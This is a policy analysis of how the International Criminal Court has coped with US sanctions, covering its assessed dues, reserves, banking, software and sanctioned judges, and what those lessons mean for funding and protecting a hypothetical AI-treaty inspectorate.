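The International Criminal Court pays for its regular work from assessed contributions, which it sets by adjusting the United Nations scale of dues for the states that have not joined the court. *Assessed Contributions for 2025*, a letter from the court to members' embassies, divides a bill of 194.6 million euros using a provisional version of that scale. Japan owed 14.6 per cent, Germany 12.0, the United Kingdom 8.4 and France 8.2.

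If Japan refused to pay, the International Criminal Court (ICC) would lose about eight weeks' worth of spending a year, but the shortfall would not affect its operations immediately. On 31 March 2025, Japan had paid nothing towards that year's bill, but the court still had 100.3 million euros in its main fund, enough for roughly six months' spending (figures from the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2025)).

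A coercing state that wants votes has reason to start with small countries, as diplomats said the United States did in the shipping talks. But it would have to sway large countries to cut deeply into a budget. The seven states now leaving the ICC owed a combined 0.2 per cent of its 2025 dues, while Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada together owed 55 per cent. These six are American allies with a great deal to lose in a quarrel with Washington, though all but Japan had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of March.

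A ceiling on each member's share of the budget limits how much any one member can withhold. The United Nations maximum of 22 per cent also applies to the ICC, but it has no effect there at present because the largest contributor pays well below it. It would matter in an AI treaty that included the United States or China. On an annual budget of 120 million euros, a member at the ceiling could withhold 26.4 million a year. But a 22 per cent ceiling requires at least five members, since four paying the maximum would cover only 88 per cent of the budget. An agreement funded by two powers therefore could not use a 22 per cent ceiling. Under the ISIA draft, the council would set the ceiling.

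### Losing the vote for not paying

ICC members must pay by 1 January or within 30 days of receiving the bill, whichever is later. A member loses its vote once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two full years. A state that stopped paying in January 2027 would therefore keep its vote until January 2029. This penalty comes far too late to help a body through a crisis, and it would do little to deter a government that plans to leave.

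The rule has worked poorly against long-standing debtors. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the arrears of States Parties* (2025), 13 states had no vote in October 2025, and one of them had been in arrears for close to two decades. The Assembly's secretariat had just invited the debtors to take part in a survey about their arrears, and none had shown interest. Two states owed most of the arrears from earlier years in March 2025. Venezuela, with debts going back to 2014, accounted for more than 60 per cent, and Argentina for another 20 per cent.

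The Assembly can let a debtor vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. Nine states asked for this before a special session in July 2025, and the Assembly granted all nine requests. In December 2025 the ICC's members adopted a procedure and criteria for these waivers, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action. Approving every request weakens the penalty, but a verification body needs some form of the exception. Without it, a member could lose its vote because sanctions had led a New York bank to freeze its dues. The treaty could name blocked payments as a ground for keeping the vote and require the member to show that it had tried to pay.

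### Early dues and early salaries

In 2025, ICC members paid earlier than usual because of the threat of sanctions. In December 2024 the court had sent embassies a follow-up note, also headed *Assessed Contributions for 2025* (2024), asking them to help reduce the risk from possible financial sanctions. By 28 February the court had received 74 per cent of the year's dues. The Assembly's bureau calls this a significant increase on the same point in earlier years and attributes it to the court's appeal.

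By the end of April the figure was about 93 per cent. The April rise almost exactly equalled Japan's bill, so the timing of Japan's payment probably explains most of it. A body that expects financial trouble could ask its largest contributors to pay earlier, which would cost them a little interest and require no change to the treaty.

The International Criminal Court seems to have used money it received early to pay its staff in advance. In January 2025, before Trump signed the sanctions order, two sources told Reuters that the court had paid salaries three months ahead (The Algemeiner, *International Criminal Court Prepares for Possible US Sanctions*, 2025). That September, three sources said that staff had been paid for the rest of the year, according to Dawn (2025). All five sources are anonymous, but the two accounts are consistent, and Dawn adds that the court had paid staff in advance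 before.

Staff costs are about 73 per cent of the ICC's regular budget, so three months of salaries come to some 35 million euros. The court could probably advance staff that much in September only because members had paid more than 90 per cent of their dues by August. Paying early moves money out of an account that a bank might later freeze or close, but it leaves the court with less cash for anything else, and the court would have to recover the advance from anyone who resigned.

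### Voluntary gifts

A donor can withdraw all of its funding, usually by declining to renew it. By August 2024, donors to the ICC prosecutor's technology fund had delivered 31.2 million of the 33.8 million euros they had pledged, according to a statement to the ICC Assembly of States Parties (2024). But even when donors keep their promises, the court has to find other money once the gifts end. In 2025, the court's budget committee reported that three trust funds supporting its computing were running down. These funds had been paying for software licences and the replacement of old hardware, which are essential to the court and will have to be paid for from its regular budget.

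Governments also lend staff to the court, and that help can shrink quickly too. The prosecutor's office had 54 seconded national experts in September 2024 and 42 at the end of March 2025.

Money tied to particular projects can fall faster still. The International Development Law Organization budgeted for 39.3 million euros of such funding in 2025 and 25.0 million in 2026, a drop of 36 per cent, while its untied income rose slightly (IDLO, 2025). This gives a realistic idea of how much an inspectorate dependent on gifts could lose from one budget to the next, though it isn't evidence of coercion, since donors cut back for many reasons.

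Sanctions make gifts even less reliable because they can scare off many donors at once or prohibit them from giving. An AI inspectorate that relied on American foundations could lose all of them on the day it was sanctioned. Gifts are better suited to research and training, which can be postponed, than to inspectors' salaries.

### Fees on the inspected industry

A fee on AI chips or data centres would spread the cost of verification over the companies that make it necessary, and could raise a lot of money from a rich industry without asking finance ministries for more. But there are few leading companies, and many are American. A US ban like the one on dealings with the ICC would also bind their foreign subsidiaries, so one decision in Washington could stop every American company from paying the fee, even for data centres in member countries.

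There is also a long-standing objection to having companies pay for their own inspections. Suppose ten companies each pay 12 million euros a year towards a 120-million-euro budget. If the inspectors report a violation and the treaty forces one company to close its data centres, the inspection body loses more than a month's income. With a fee per chip, the body's income would rise as the industry it is supposed to restrain grows. These incentives can affect judgement even without bribery, especially when the budget is tight.

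Member governments could collect the fee under their own tax laws and pay the body a fixed sum, regardless of how much they raised. The inspectors would then have no direct financial interest in any company. American companies would pay tax to a member government instead of sending money to a listed organisation, which should be easier to defend as lawful. But this would in effect be an assessed contribution funded by a tax, and the US government might still object, as it did to the shipping charge.

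### An endowment

With an endowment, members give the body capital and it pays its expenses from the investment returns. No member can take back what it has given, so an endowment is the best protection against a state that stops paying. It is also expensive. If the body could safely spend 4 per cent of the capital each year, a budget of 120 million euros would need an endowment of 3 billion euros, or 25 years of dues in advance.

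An endowment is badly exposed to an asset freeze. A government with power over the investments might freeze decades of funding in a day, while a member that withholds its dues removes only its share of one year's income. Members might also dislike an inspectorate that no longer had to ask them for money. A small endowment, held where a likely opponent could not freeze it, might reasonably pay for a few essential posts.

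| Source of income | What one payer can remove | How soon the body feels it | Effect of an American listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Its share, up to any ceiling | Often months | Dues remain payable, but banks may stop them |
| Voluntary gifts | Its whole gift | At the next instalment | American donors need a licence |
| Fees paid directly by companies | Its own fee | At the next bill | American companies and their foreign subsidiaries need a licence |
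| Endowment | Nothing it has already given | Not at all | Assets within American reach are frozen at once |

Assessed contributions are the safest basis for the regular budget if the membership is broad. The body still needs a reserve, because sanctions can interrupt payments from many willing members at once.

### What the ICC keeps in reserve

The ICC has two main reserves. The working capital fund covers bills while dues are late, and the contingency fund covers unforeseeable costs. On 31 March 2025 they held 11.5 million and 5.6 million euros, together about one month's spending.

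Members set the working capital fund at one-twelfth of the previous year's budget, which would have been a little over 15 million euros. But they allow the court to fill it only from surpluses and late payments of old dues. This makes the fund hardest to fill when the court is short of cash, because it then has no surplus.

The two reserves are small even compared with ordinary arrears. Over the ten years to 2024, unpaid dues at the end of the year ranged from 13 to 26 per cent of the budget. At the peak, in 2022, members owed 40.7 million euros, more than twice what the reserves held in 2025.

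The threat of sanctions has led members to loosen the rules somewhat. In 2025 they let the court use the contingency fund for sanctions costs, and the court soon gave notice that it might need the money. The budget committee later recommended renewing this special access for 2026 and raising the fund's target to 10 million euros, which would pay for less than three weeks of the court's work. It also wanted members to consider refilling the fund automatically through their dues, a proposal that Human Rights Watch supported.

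### A reserve for an invented body

A hypothetical AI inspectorate has a budget of 120 million euros a year, or 10 million a month. In a crisis it could postpone some work, but it would still need 7 million a month. Sanctions cut off all its income for three months. New payment routes then bring in 6 million a month, 60 per cent of the normal amount, for the next six months.

During the complete cut-off the body needs its full 7 million each month from savings. After that it is short by only 1 million a month. The reserve it needs, in millions of euros, is:

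3 × 7 + 6 × (7 − 6) = 27

That is 22.5 per cent of its annual budget. If its reserves were as large relative to its budget as the ICC's, it would have between 10 and 11 million euros, which would run out about halfway through the second month.

The next table varies the length of the cut-off and the share of income that returns during the six months after it. The amounts are in millions of euros.

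| Months with no income | 50% returns | 60% returns | 70% returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| 6 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| 12 | 96 | 90 | 84 |

The size of the reserve depends mostly on how long the complete cut-off lasts. Each extra month of it adds 7 million euros, while an extra month at 60 per cent of income adds only 1 million. Once income returns to 70 per cent, it covers the essential work and no reserve is needed for the partial months. Spending money on restoring some payments quickly may therefore do more good than adding it to the reserve. If a tested backup route shortened the cut-off from three months to one, the reserve could be 14 million euros smaller.

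The reserve also depends on getting essential spending right, because it counts in all nine months. If essential spending is 8 million a month instead of 7 million, the reserve rises from 27 million to 36 million. The body can reduce this spending by deciding in advance which inspections to postpone, whereas the sanctioning government strongly influences how long the cut-off lasts. Seven million may well be too low, given that salaries alone take 73 per cent of the ICC's regular budget, before any rent, software or travel. The calculation also leaves out the cost of replacing suppliers in a hurry.

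The timing of payments and sanctions could change the result considerably. The example assumes that income arrives evenly through the year, but a body whose members pay in January may hold most of a year's money by spring. If sanctions began in November, it would have much less left.

### Objections to holding a reserve

Members dislike paying into reserves that sit unused. Human Rights Watch notes that from 2022 to 2024 the ICC's members approved smaller budget increases than the court had requested or its budget committee had recommended. For 2026 the court asked for only 1.1 per cent more, emphasising the need to survive disruption, and the committee still proposed a small cut. Governments that bargain over sums like these won't readily add a fifth or more to a year's bill to prepare for an emergency that may not happen.

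The hypothetical inspectorate could spread the cost of its 27 million euro reserve over five years by adding 4.5 per cent to every member's dues. A member with a 15 per cent share would pay an extra 810,000 euros a year. The treaty could treat these payments as advances that still belong to the members and would be returned if the body closed. Members could also keep the money themselves and promise to send it within days of a call. That would be cheaper, but it would give the sanctioning state time to pressure them not to pay, and it would require a working payment route just when sanctions might have blocked it.

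A reserve is useless if the bank holding it refuses to pay. If a bank blocked half of the 27 million euros, the rest would cover less than two months of the complete cut-off. Collecting dues early increases this risk because it leaves more money in the account. The body therefore needs to spread its reserve across banks and currencies that no single government can easily reach all at once.

The body need not keep all of its reserve in a bank. It can prepay salaries, rent and insurance when sanctions look likely, as the ICC reportedly did with its salaries. Prepayment works best with staff and landlords whom the sanctions do not bind. An American software company might have to cut off service even if the body had paid well in advance.

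## Bank accounts, payments and software

The ICC began moving its money and files away from American companies long before the United States listed the court. Its registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, told Politico in October 2026 that the court had spent 20 months protecting its finances from the dollar, which puts the start in February 2025, when Trump signed the sanctions order. The court had spent another six months replacing American technology with open-source software, which anyone may run and change without the maker's permission.

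Of the outlets that carried the interview, Habertürk gives the most detail on banking, in *UCM'den AB'ye ABD yaptırımlarına karşı "bir an önce" harekete geçme çağrısı*. The court writes its contracts in euros and has had all its staff open bank accounts in Europe. It also checks payments to each supplier for any involvement of an American person, bank or currency. Европейская правда's *В МУС призвали Еврокомиссию отреагировать на санкции США в отношении суда* (2026) reports that the court went from using dozens of banks to a few, because most were unwilling to make payments shielded from the dollar.

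These reports don't include the cost of the changes. Checking each supplier takes staff time, and a court with so few banks has little bargaining power with them. The protection is also incomplete. Zavala Giler told the members in December that some banks were still refusing the court's transactions. He had already warned in the interview UNN quotes that Europe's financial sovereignty was in question if the court could not make euro payments in Europe without American links.

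### Why euros are not enough

A euro payment can still fail if an American group owns one of the banks, an American employee has to approve the transfer, or a European bank fears losing its dollar business. The supplier may also refuse to sell. A Dutch company that sells most of its network sensors in the United States might drop an inspectorate in Vienna as a customer, even if both their banks would handle the payment.

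According to Valori's *Chi decide chi può avere un conto in Europa?*, EU law requires banks to freeze accounts only for people and organisations on EU or UN sanctions lists. Banks also follow the American list because a bank shut out of dollar payments and the main card networks might be unable to process payments for any of its customers.

Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, says that European banks apply American sanctions automatically and can block an account within hours (mitk.am, *ԵՄ օրենսդիրները հանձնաժողովին ասում են՝ արգելափակեք ՄՔԴ-ի նկատմամբ ԱՄՆ պատժամիջոցները*, 2026). Gotink is campaigning for the International Criminal Court, but his description fits the way banks screen payments. If the screening software contains the American sanctions list, it can stop a payment before anyone checks whether the law requires it.

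The ICC has had the same trouble with insurance. It had to end its relationship with Axa, according to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*. Because Axa is French, the American ban did not bind its head office, but the company does business in the United States.

Some payments involve dollars even though neither the payer nor the recipient uses them. A bank that changes euros into a thinly traded currency often buys dollars first, then uses them to buy that currency. The Irish Times' *ICC judges wanted Netanyahu arrested. Now they're being targeted by Trump* (2025) lists such conversions among the transactions that have become impossible for Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC. An inspectorate could face the same problem when paying a local driver or laboratory far from Europe. It could hold small balances in the currencies it needs most, but it would first have to find a bank in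 each country willing to keep them.

Card payments depend even more heavily on American companies. Guillou's bank cancelled his Visa card because the system is American, according to the AFP report *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. Agence Europe cites a European Central Bank figure that international card systems handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024. Valori says that 13 euro-area countries rely on these systems entirely. A judge can do most of his work without a card, but inspectors need to book flights and hotels, sometimes at a few hours' notice. Before its first urgent trip, a listed inspectorate would need an agreement with travel agents who accept bank transfers.

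### Choosing a bank

In a speech in May 2026, Fatou Bensouda, a former ICC prosecutor, called on states to create protected banking channels for the court, its staff and its authorised contractors (Irish Examiner, *US sanctions on members of international criminal court 'thuggish' and 'bullying'*). States could do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the bank could lose and who can order it to help.

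| Option | Do the rules allow it? | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank with little American business | Yes, if the bank agrees | Handles salaries, bills and dues | A sanctions listing could ruin a small bank |
| Several banks in different countries | Yes, if they agree | The body survives one refusal | One American threat can reach them all |
| National central bank in the euro area | Yes | Hard to threaten | Banks of staff and suppliers can still refuse its payments |
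| European Central Bank | Yes, but it has no duty to agree | Hardest to threaten | Governments cannot order it to open the account |
| Bank for International Settlements | Probably, if its board agrees | Central banks could pay dues inside it | Unsuited to everyday payments |
| Special payment company | Yes, if states set one up | Has no other business to lose | Still needs a bank and willing suppliers |

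A commercial bank with little American business has less reason to refuse the account, but few banks have no American business at all. Even a local savings bank usually offers customers Visa or Mastercard and sends dollars abroad through a larger bank. The 56 members of the European Parliament whose letter Valori describes think a smaller bank could not bear the risk of losing those services on its own. Large banks can bear more risk, but they have more American business to protect. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) warns that the court will lose its Dutch banks if they follow American rules for fear of fines in the billions.

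The inspectorate could also lose much of its savings if an American sanctions listing brought down a small bank that held them. European deposit insurance normally covers 100,000 euros per customer at each bank, while the ICC held about 100 million euros in its main fund in March 2025. A government guarantee for the deposit would deal with this risk, and members could agree to share the cost.

Using several banks protects the body if one of them decides to stop serving it. If three banks each held a third of the 27-million-euro reserve calculated for the invented inspectorate, losing one would leave 18 million, enough for about two and a half months of essential spending. But three European banks with large dollar businesses might all close the body's accounts in the same week. Banks with different owners and different routes for foreign payments would be safer, even if that means using fewer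 banks.

### Accounts at central banks

On 2 December 2026 Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights asked the European Union to give the ICC access to the European Central Bank (ECB). Their joint statement, Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026), warns that the court could soon be unable to use basic banking services. Common Dreams reports that the groups want the court to have an account at the ECB so that it could bypass banks vulnerable to American pressure. They cite Article 23 of the ECB's statute, which allows banking transactions with international organisations.

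Article 23 of the ECB's statute permits it to open an account for the court. It also covers the national central banks of the euro area, so the Dutch or Austrian central bank could open one on the same basis. But the article does not require any of them to do so. European governments could ask the ECB to help the court but could not order it to, because the EU treaties protect its independence. The ECB's governing council might well hesitate to accept a customer that mainly wants the account to escape American sanctions.

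A host state would probably have more influence over its national central bank. The ECB's statute lets national central banks perform extra functions unless the governing council finds, by two-thirds of the votes cast, that these interfere with the system's tasks. The host's parliament could therefore pass a law requiring its central bank to hold the body's account. It would be wise to do this before the seat agreement takes effect, since a host that has promised the body an account may otherwise be unable to provide one quickly.

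A central bank's great advantage is that the United States would find it very hard to punish. Doing so would mean threatening the institution that issues the euro or runs part of its payment system, which would affect every American bank doing business in Europe. Retaliation would still be possible, but the United States would need a much stronger reason than it would to retaliate against a savings bank.

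A central bank account would still leave the last step of a payment exposed. If the inspectorate paid a salary from an account at the ECB, the employee's own bank would see who sent the money and could refuse it. Dues from member governments would be safer, since they could go from one central bank to another. The inspectorate would therefore keep its reserve and collect its dues at the central bank, but to spend the money it would still need an ordinary bank or some assurance from the banks of its staff and suppliers.

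Publicly owned banks might help. Amnesty and the federation propose a coalition of them, chosen for their limited exposure to American jurisdiction, to serve sanctioned officials and human-rights organisations. They say public banks have served sanctioned customers before. A government can cover losses at a bank it owns, which private shareholders may refuse to do, and could extend the bank's services to an inspectorate's suppliers.

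### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) mainly serves central banks, but its statutes let its board accept other deposits that the board considers within the bank's functions, which could include an inspectorate's reserve. A member's central bank could then pay dues by moving money from its own BIS account to the inspectorate's, without using a correspondent bank. The bank's immunities, including those under the 1936 protocol, would also cover the money.

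The United States would have some say in this, because the chair of the Federal Reserve sits on the board. The statutes allow a central bank to stop a BIS operation in its own currency or market. The Federal Reserve could therefore block a dollar account but probably not a euro account, where the right to object would belong to the euro area's central banks. The board as a whole might still prefer to avoid a dispute, since the BIS depends on central banks cooperating even when their governments do not.

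The BIS would be a better place for savings than for daily spending, because payments for salaries and invoices would have to go through commercial banks, which could refuse them just as they could refuse payments from the ECB.

### A special payment company

States could also create a company to make payments that banks refuse. Instex, the European channel for trade with Iran, was one such company, designed to match debts so that no money had to move between Europe and Iran. A European importer who owed money to an Iranian seller would instead pay a European exporter, and an Iranian buyer who owed that exporter would pay the Iranian seller.

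Matching works only if there is trade in both directions and companies are willing to take part. An inspectorate sells nothing, so its money mostly flows one way, from the members to its staff and suppliers. But it could use a simpler form of matching, in which the money never enters an account in its name. If Germany owed 4 million euros in dues and the inspectorate owed German suppliers the same amount, Germany could pay the suppliers directly and the inspectorate could mark the dues as paid.

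This arrangement would have its own drawbacks. Germany would learn what the inspectorate was buying and could delay an inspection it disliked by paying late. Auditors would need to confirm that each invoice was real. A small member with no suppliers on its territory would have to send its money to a member that had some. The suppliers would still be providing goods to a listed body, so the United States could list them for that even though a European treasury had paid the bill.

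Unlike a normal bank, a dedicated payment company has no dollar business or other customers to lose, so sanctioning it would do less damage than sanctioning a bank with a million depositors. But the company would need an account somewhere, and the bank holding it would have to choose between serving the company and keeping its own dollar business. If governments owned the company and a central bank held its account, its payments would be much harder to stop.

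The ICC's supporters have some reason to expect better cooperation from companies than traders with Iran had. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* argues that the court's everyday suppliers, such as caterers and electricity companies, have much less American business to protect than the banks that once handled Iranian trade. That seems right for caterers, but the argument is weaker for an AI inspectorate, because its suppliers would include cloud companies and makers of specialised electronics, many of them with large American markets.

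### Replacing the court's software

The ICC became dependent on American software without much discussion of the risk. In *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (Justice Info, 2026), Herman von Hebel, who became registrar in 2013, recalls that people at the court cared about going paperless and did not yet consider a supplier's nationality. The article also cites someone who remembered a 2018 internal overview in which three of the court's five main software products came from Microsoft.

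On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German interior ministry founded in 2022. No supplier can cancel the right to use open-source code, and the court can pay another company to maintain it. The court still needs servers and people to fix the programs.

The prosecutor's evidence systems were harder to replace. In 2022 the office began Project Harmony, a new evidence platform that the European Union helped to fund. Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped to design and build it. The court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for software to store and review evidence. The contract should run out in 2027, the year Licence 13 expires. In 2023 the office added eVault, a storage service from a Boston company.

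Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info earlier in 2026 that the court was still working with Microsoft and that it was unclear how far it had got in leaving. By October Zavala Giler was saying that the court had moved to open-source software. The published accounts of his interview mention no replacement for Relativity or eVault, so his claim is better evidence that the court has replaced its office software than that it has replaced its evidence platform. Moving evidence is a larger task because the court must show who has handled each file and keep years of lawyers' notes and labels attached to the right documents.

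American companies may still supply software and cloud services under Licence 14, but Zavala Giler says nobody can guarantee that this exemption will last, and that he can no longer rely on American technology companies. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University reads the licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. If he is right, Washington has a commercial reason to keep the licence, though it could still decide that hurting the court matters more.

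American sanctions can affect European suppliers too. Valori reports that they have hit Autistici/Inventati, a Tuscan collective that provided email and websites to activists. An inspectorate should therefore be able to move its software to a new host, whoever runs the current one. To do this, it needs to keep its own copies of the code and data in formats that other programs can read.

### The prosecutor's email

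The best-known warning about the ICC's software is also disputed. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The agency repeated the claim that December, writing that Microsoft had cancelled his court email address (*Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, in The Independent).

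Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped the account, telling reporters that its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". That October a Microsoft spokesperson said that nothing prevented the company from serving the court in future.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Khan could have lost his email account while the court kept its contract. Smith was quoted on services to the court, and the Associated Press reported on Khan's account. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Khan but not the court, so American law barred Microsoft from serving him, though it could keep the court as a customer.

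It is unclear whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court's own administrators did so to keep the rest of the service lawful. Smith's denial counts against Microsoft having done it, but the company had a strong interest in reassuring its other government customers. The evidence supports the claim that Khan lost the use of his account, but not the common version in which Microsoft cut off the court.

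A state can sanction an inspectorate's director without sanctioning the inspectorate, so the inspectorate should plan for its director alone losing access to email. If it runs its own mail server, the director can keep the same address. If it rents email from an American company, it should at least own the domain name and keep copies of the messages, so that it can move one person's mailbox within a day.

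### Suppliers an AI inspectorate would need

The ICC can switch to a different word processor, but an AI inspectorate would need some things that have no substitute, because it would be checking particular companies' chips and models.

**Cloud computing** is among the easier services to replace. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews, but European companies such as OVHcloud and Hetzner can store records and run ordinary software. They are less independent for AI, because their most powerful AI servers generally use Nvidia chips. A body that reran declared training computations would want chips like those the developer had used. It could buy them before a crisis and keep spares, since sanctions do not stop existing chips from working.

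**Chip makers' keys** are a much more serious dependence. Some AI chips can prove what they are and which firmware they run, firmware being the built-in software that controls the hardware. The check, called remote attestation, works roughly like this:

1. The maker puts a secret digital key in each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it.
2. When an inspector asks, the chip uses the key to sign a report on its firmware and settings.
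3. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the maker's certificate.
4. It then compares the firmware with the maker's list of approved versions and checks that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate.

Only the maker can certify its own chips or say which firmware is genuine, so no other company could take over if Nvidia could no longer deal with the inspectorate. The inspectors could keep checking existing chips with saved certificates and firmware lists, but they would become less certain with every firmware update. Within a year or two, many reports might show firmware versions they could not recognise.

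Member governments could require chip makers to deposit certificates and firmware lists with a national authority as a condition of sale. They would have to do so before the inspectorate is sanctioned. The American ban covers goods and services provided for the benefit of a sanctioned body, as The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains, so an American maker might refuse to give new lists to a government it expected to pass them to the inspectorate. The inspectorate should also have checks that do not depend on the maker's cooperation, such as power sensors, network monitors and seals.

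**Purpose-built verification hardware** would avoid relying on data from the chips being inspected. But engineers need specialised software to design it. The leading suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the other large supplier is based in the United States but owned by Germany's Siemens. An inspectorate could finish a simple design, store everything needed to make it and have a factory in Asia or Europe produce a large batch. Correcting a flaw discovered after a listing would be harder.

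**Laboratory tools** are easier to obtain. Inspectors might use electron microscopes to look for hidden changes in a chip and electrical instruments to measure its power use. Germany's Zeiss and Japan's JEOL and Hitachi make electron microscopes, and Germany's Rohde & Schwarz makes electrical test equipment. These companies also sell to American customers, so they might still refuse to supply the inspectorate. A laboratory in a member state could own the machines and do the work under contract, so the inspectorate would not have to buy them.

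**Access to AI models** covers two needs. Inspectors might use a model to search data-centre records. France's Mistral and several Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, so inspectors could run one on their own computers and keep using it even if its maker stopped dealing with them. But if the treaty requires inspectors to test an American company's unpublished model, only that company can provide it. The company could refuse on the ground that granting access would be a service to a listed body.

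| Need | Second supplier outside the United States today | What that supplier cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and ordinary cloud computing | Yes, several in Europe | Powerful AI servers without American chips |
| Chips for rerunning computations | Partly, mainly from China | Chips that match an American design |
| Certificates and firmware lists | No | The maker's own confirmation |
| Software for designing verification hardware | Barely | A leading product free of American links |
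| Microscopes and electrical instruments | Yes, in Germany and Japan | A guarantee that the makers will sell |
| AI models as working tools | Yes, including French and Chinese models | The best closed American models |
| An unpublished model that needs testing | No | The developer's permission |

A second supplier in China may create a different problem. If China were outside the treaty, the inspectorate would exchange one hostile government's influence for another's. If China were a member, American companies might object to inspectors using Chinese equipment in their data centres. Neutral engineers could inspect the equipment first, but few people outside the manufacturer understand it well enough to find a hidden fault.

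## Protecting inspectors, officials and outside helpers

The United States sanctioned people at the ICC for 20 months before it sanctioned the court itself, so there is a good deal of evidence about how sanctions affect individuals. An inspector who wrote an unwelcome report about an American data centre could expect much the same effects.

Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told members of the European Parliament that a European bank she had used for decades said the day after her sanctions listing that it was closing her account, and did so within days. She lost her credit cards at once and her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight, according to Justice Info's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* (2026). She has also had trouble paying bills and moving money within Europe, and said that banks can reject even transfers in euros. Expedia cancelled a hotel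 booking that her French colleague Nicolas Guillou had made in France, and he compared his life under sanctions to a return to the 1990s (Common Dreams' *ICC Judges 'Wiped Out Economically and Socially' by US Sanctions*, relaying an interview in Le Monde).

The most detailed account concerns Kimberly Prost of Canada, one of three judges suing the American government. Their lawyers write in Open Society Justice Initiative's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that HSBC froze Prost's account in New York. She cannot use any credit card, and outside the European Union and Canada she has to pay in cash. Her health insurer refuses her claims although she has paid her premiums, and she has found no other insurer. The plaintiffs have a reason to stress their losses, and no court has ruled on their allegations. But Hohler is not part of the lawsuit,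 and her account is very similar.

### Which losses the law required

The remedy for a loss depends on whether American law required the action that caused it. A European government can press a European bank to stop going further than American law requires, but it cannot make a bank in New York release an account frozen under that law.

| Loss | Did American law require it? |
|---|---|
| Bank accounts in New York (Prost and her Ugandan colleague Solomy Balungi Bossa) | Yes |
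| Accounts with Amazon, Google, Apple and Expedia | Mostly, since American companies may not serve a listed person, even in Europe |
| Cards from European banks | Yes, if the card network is American |
| Buying dollars through the American financial system | Yes |
| Entry to the United States for spouses and children | Yes, under the order's entry ban |
| Hohler's account at a European bank | No, unless the bank had an American owner |
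| Euro transfers between European banks | No, unless a US person took part |
| Health insurance claims | Only if the insurer was American, and the judges' lawyers do not name it |

American companies may also go further than the law requires. Prost told the Associated Press that an e-book she bought soon after being sanctioned later disappeared from her device. The emergency-powers law behind the sanctions exempts published information, so the seller may not have been required to remove it.

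Sanctioned people often cannot tell why a payment or service has failed. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan said that when a card fails, she is never sure whether the cause is a glitch or the sanctions. An inspectorate could give each sanctioned employee a caseworker who asks the company involved for its reasons in writing. The replies would help the employee and let member governments count how often banks refuse lawful business, which they cannot do now.

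### Pay, bank accounts and insurance

A salary payment to a listed inspector can fail because the sending or receiving bank refuses it, or because a US person has to approve it. The inspectorate can keep US persons out of payroll for listed staff. To avoid a refusal by either bank, it could find a bank in advance that is willing to handle these payments and have every employee open an account there, so that salaries move between accounts at a single bank. If that bank later refused, the whole staff would go unpaid, so the inspectorate would need a similar arrangement with a second bank.

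The European Union's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 offers some help by giving anyone legally resident in the EU the right to a basic account with deposits, cash withdrawals, a payment card and transfers within the Union. A bank must refuse if the account would break rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Member countries may also let banks refuse people who already have an account in that country, and may add other narrow exceptions. The directive does not list foreign sanctions as a ground for refusal. The bank can close an account only for a few reasons, such as deliberate illegal use, false information or two years without a transaction.

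The right to a basic account covers only consumers, so the inspectorate cannot use it to hold its own funds. It also does not protect the ordinary account an inspector already has. The basic account's card may still run on an American network, and another bank can still reject a transfer. A cautious bank might also interpret the money-laundering exception too broadly. At best, a listed inspector could use a basic account for local expenses such as rent in Vienna, but not for travel expenses such as a hotel in Nairobi.

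Emergency loans would cover the first weeks, when several accounts may close at once. If the invented inspectorate with the 27-million-euro reserve lent each of 20 listed employees three months' pay at 8,000 euros a month, the loans would total 480,000 euros, less than 2 per cent of the reserve. The inspectorate could recover the loans from later salaries. It could also book and pay for travel itself, so that nobody needed a personal card on a mission.

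Health insurance is harder to replace. *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the ICC had made new arrangements for it before October 2026, but does not mention whether they cover the listed judges. An inspectorate could run its own health fund and pay hospitals directly. But the fund would have only a few hundred members, and a couple of very expensive illnesses could exhaust it, so governments would have to guarantee claims above a certain amount. The fund would also need contracts with hospitals and air ambulances in the countries where inspectors work.

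People depend on their pension provider for decades. An inspectorate could keep listed people's pensions from being frozen by running its own fund, with investments and administrators beyond the reach of American sanctions, but a small fund is expensive to manage.

### Families, lawyers and former staff

Luz Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, told the Associated Press that her daughters can no longer attend work conferences in the United States. The son of Reine Alapini-Gansou, a judge from Benin, has given up plans to study law there, and one of her daughters, who works for an international charity, has cancelled trips. Although a host state cannot restore an American visa, it can give relatives the right to work, admit students at the fees its own citizens pay, and help a spouse find another job if their employer depends on travel to America.

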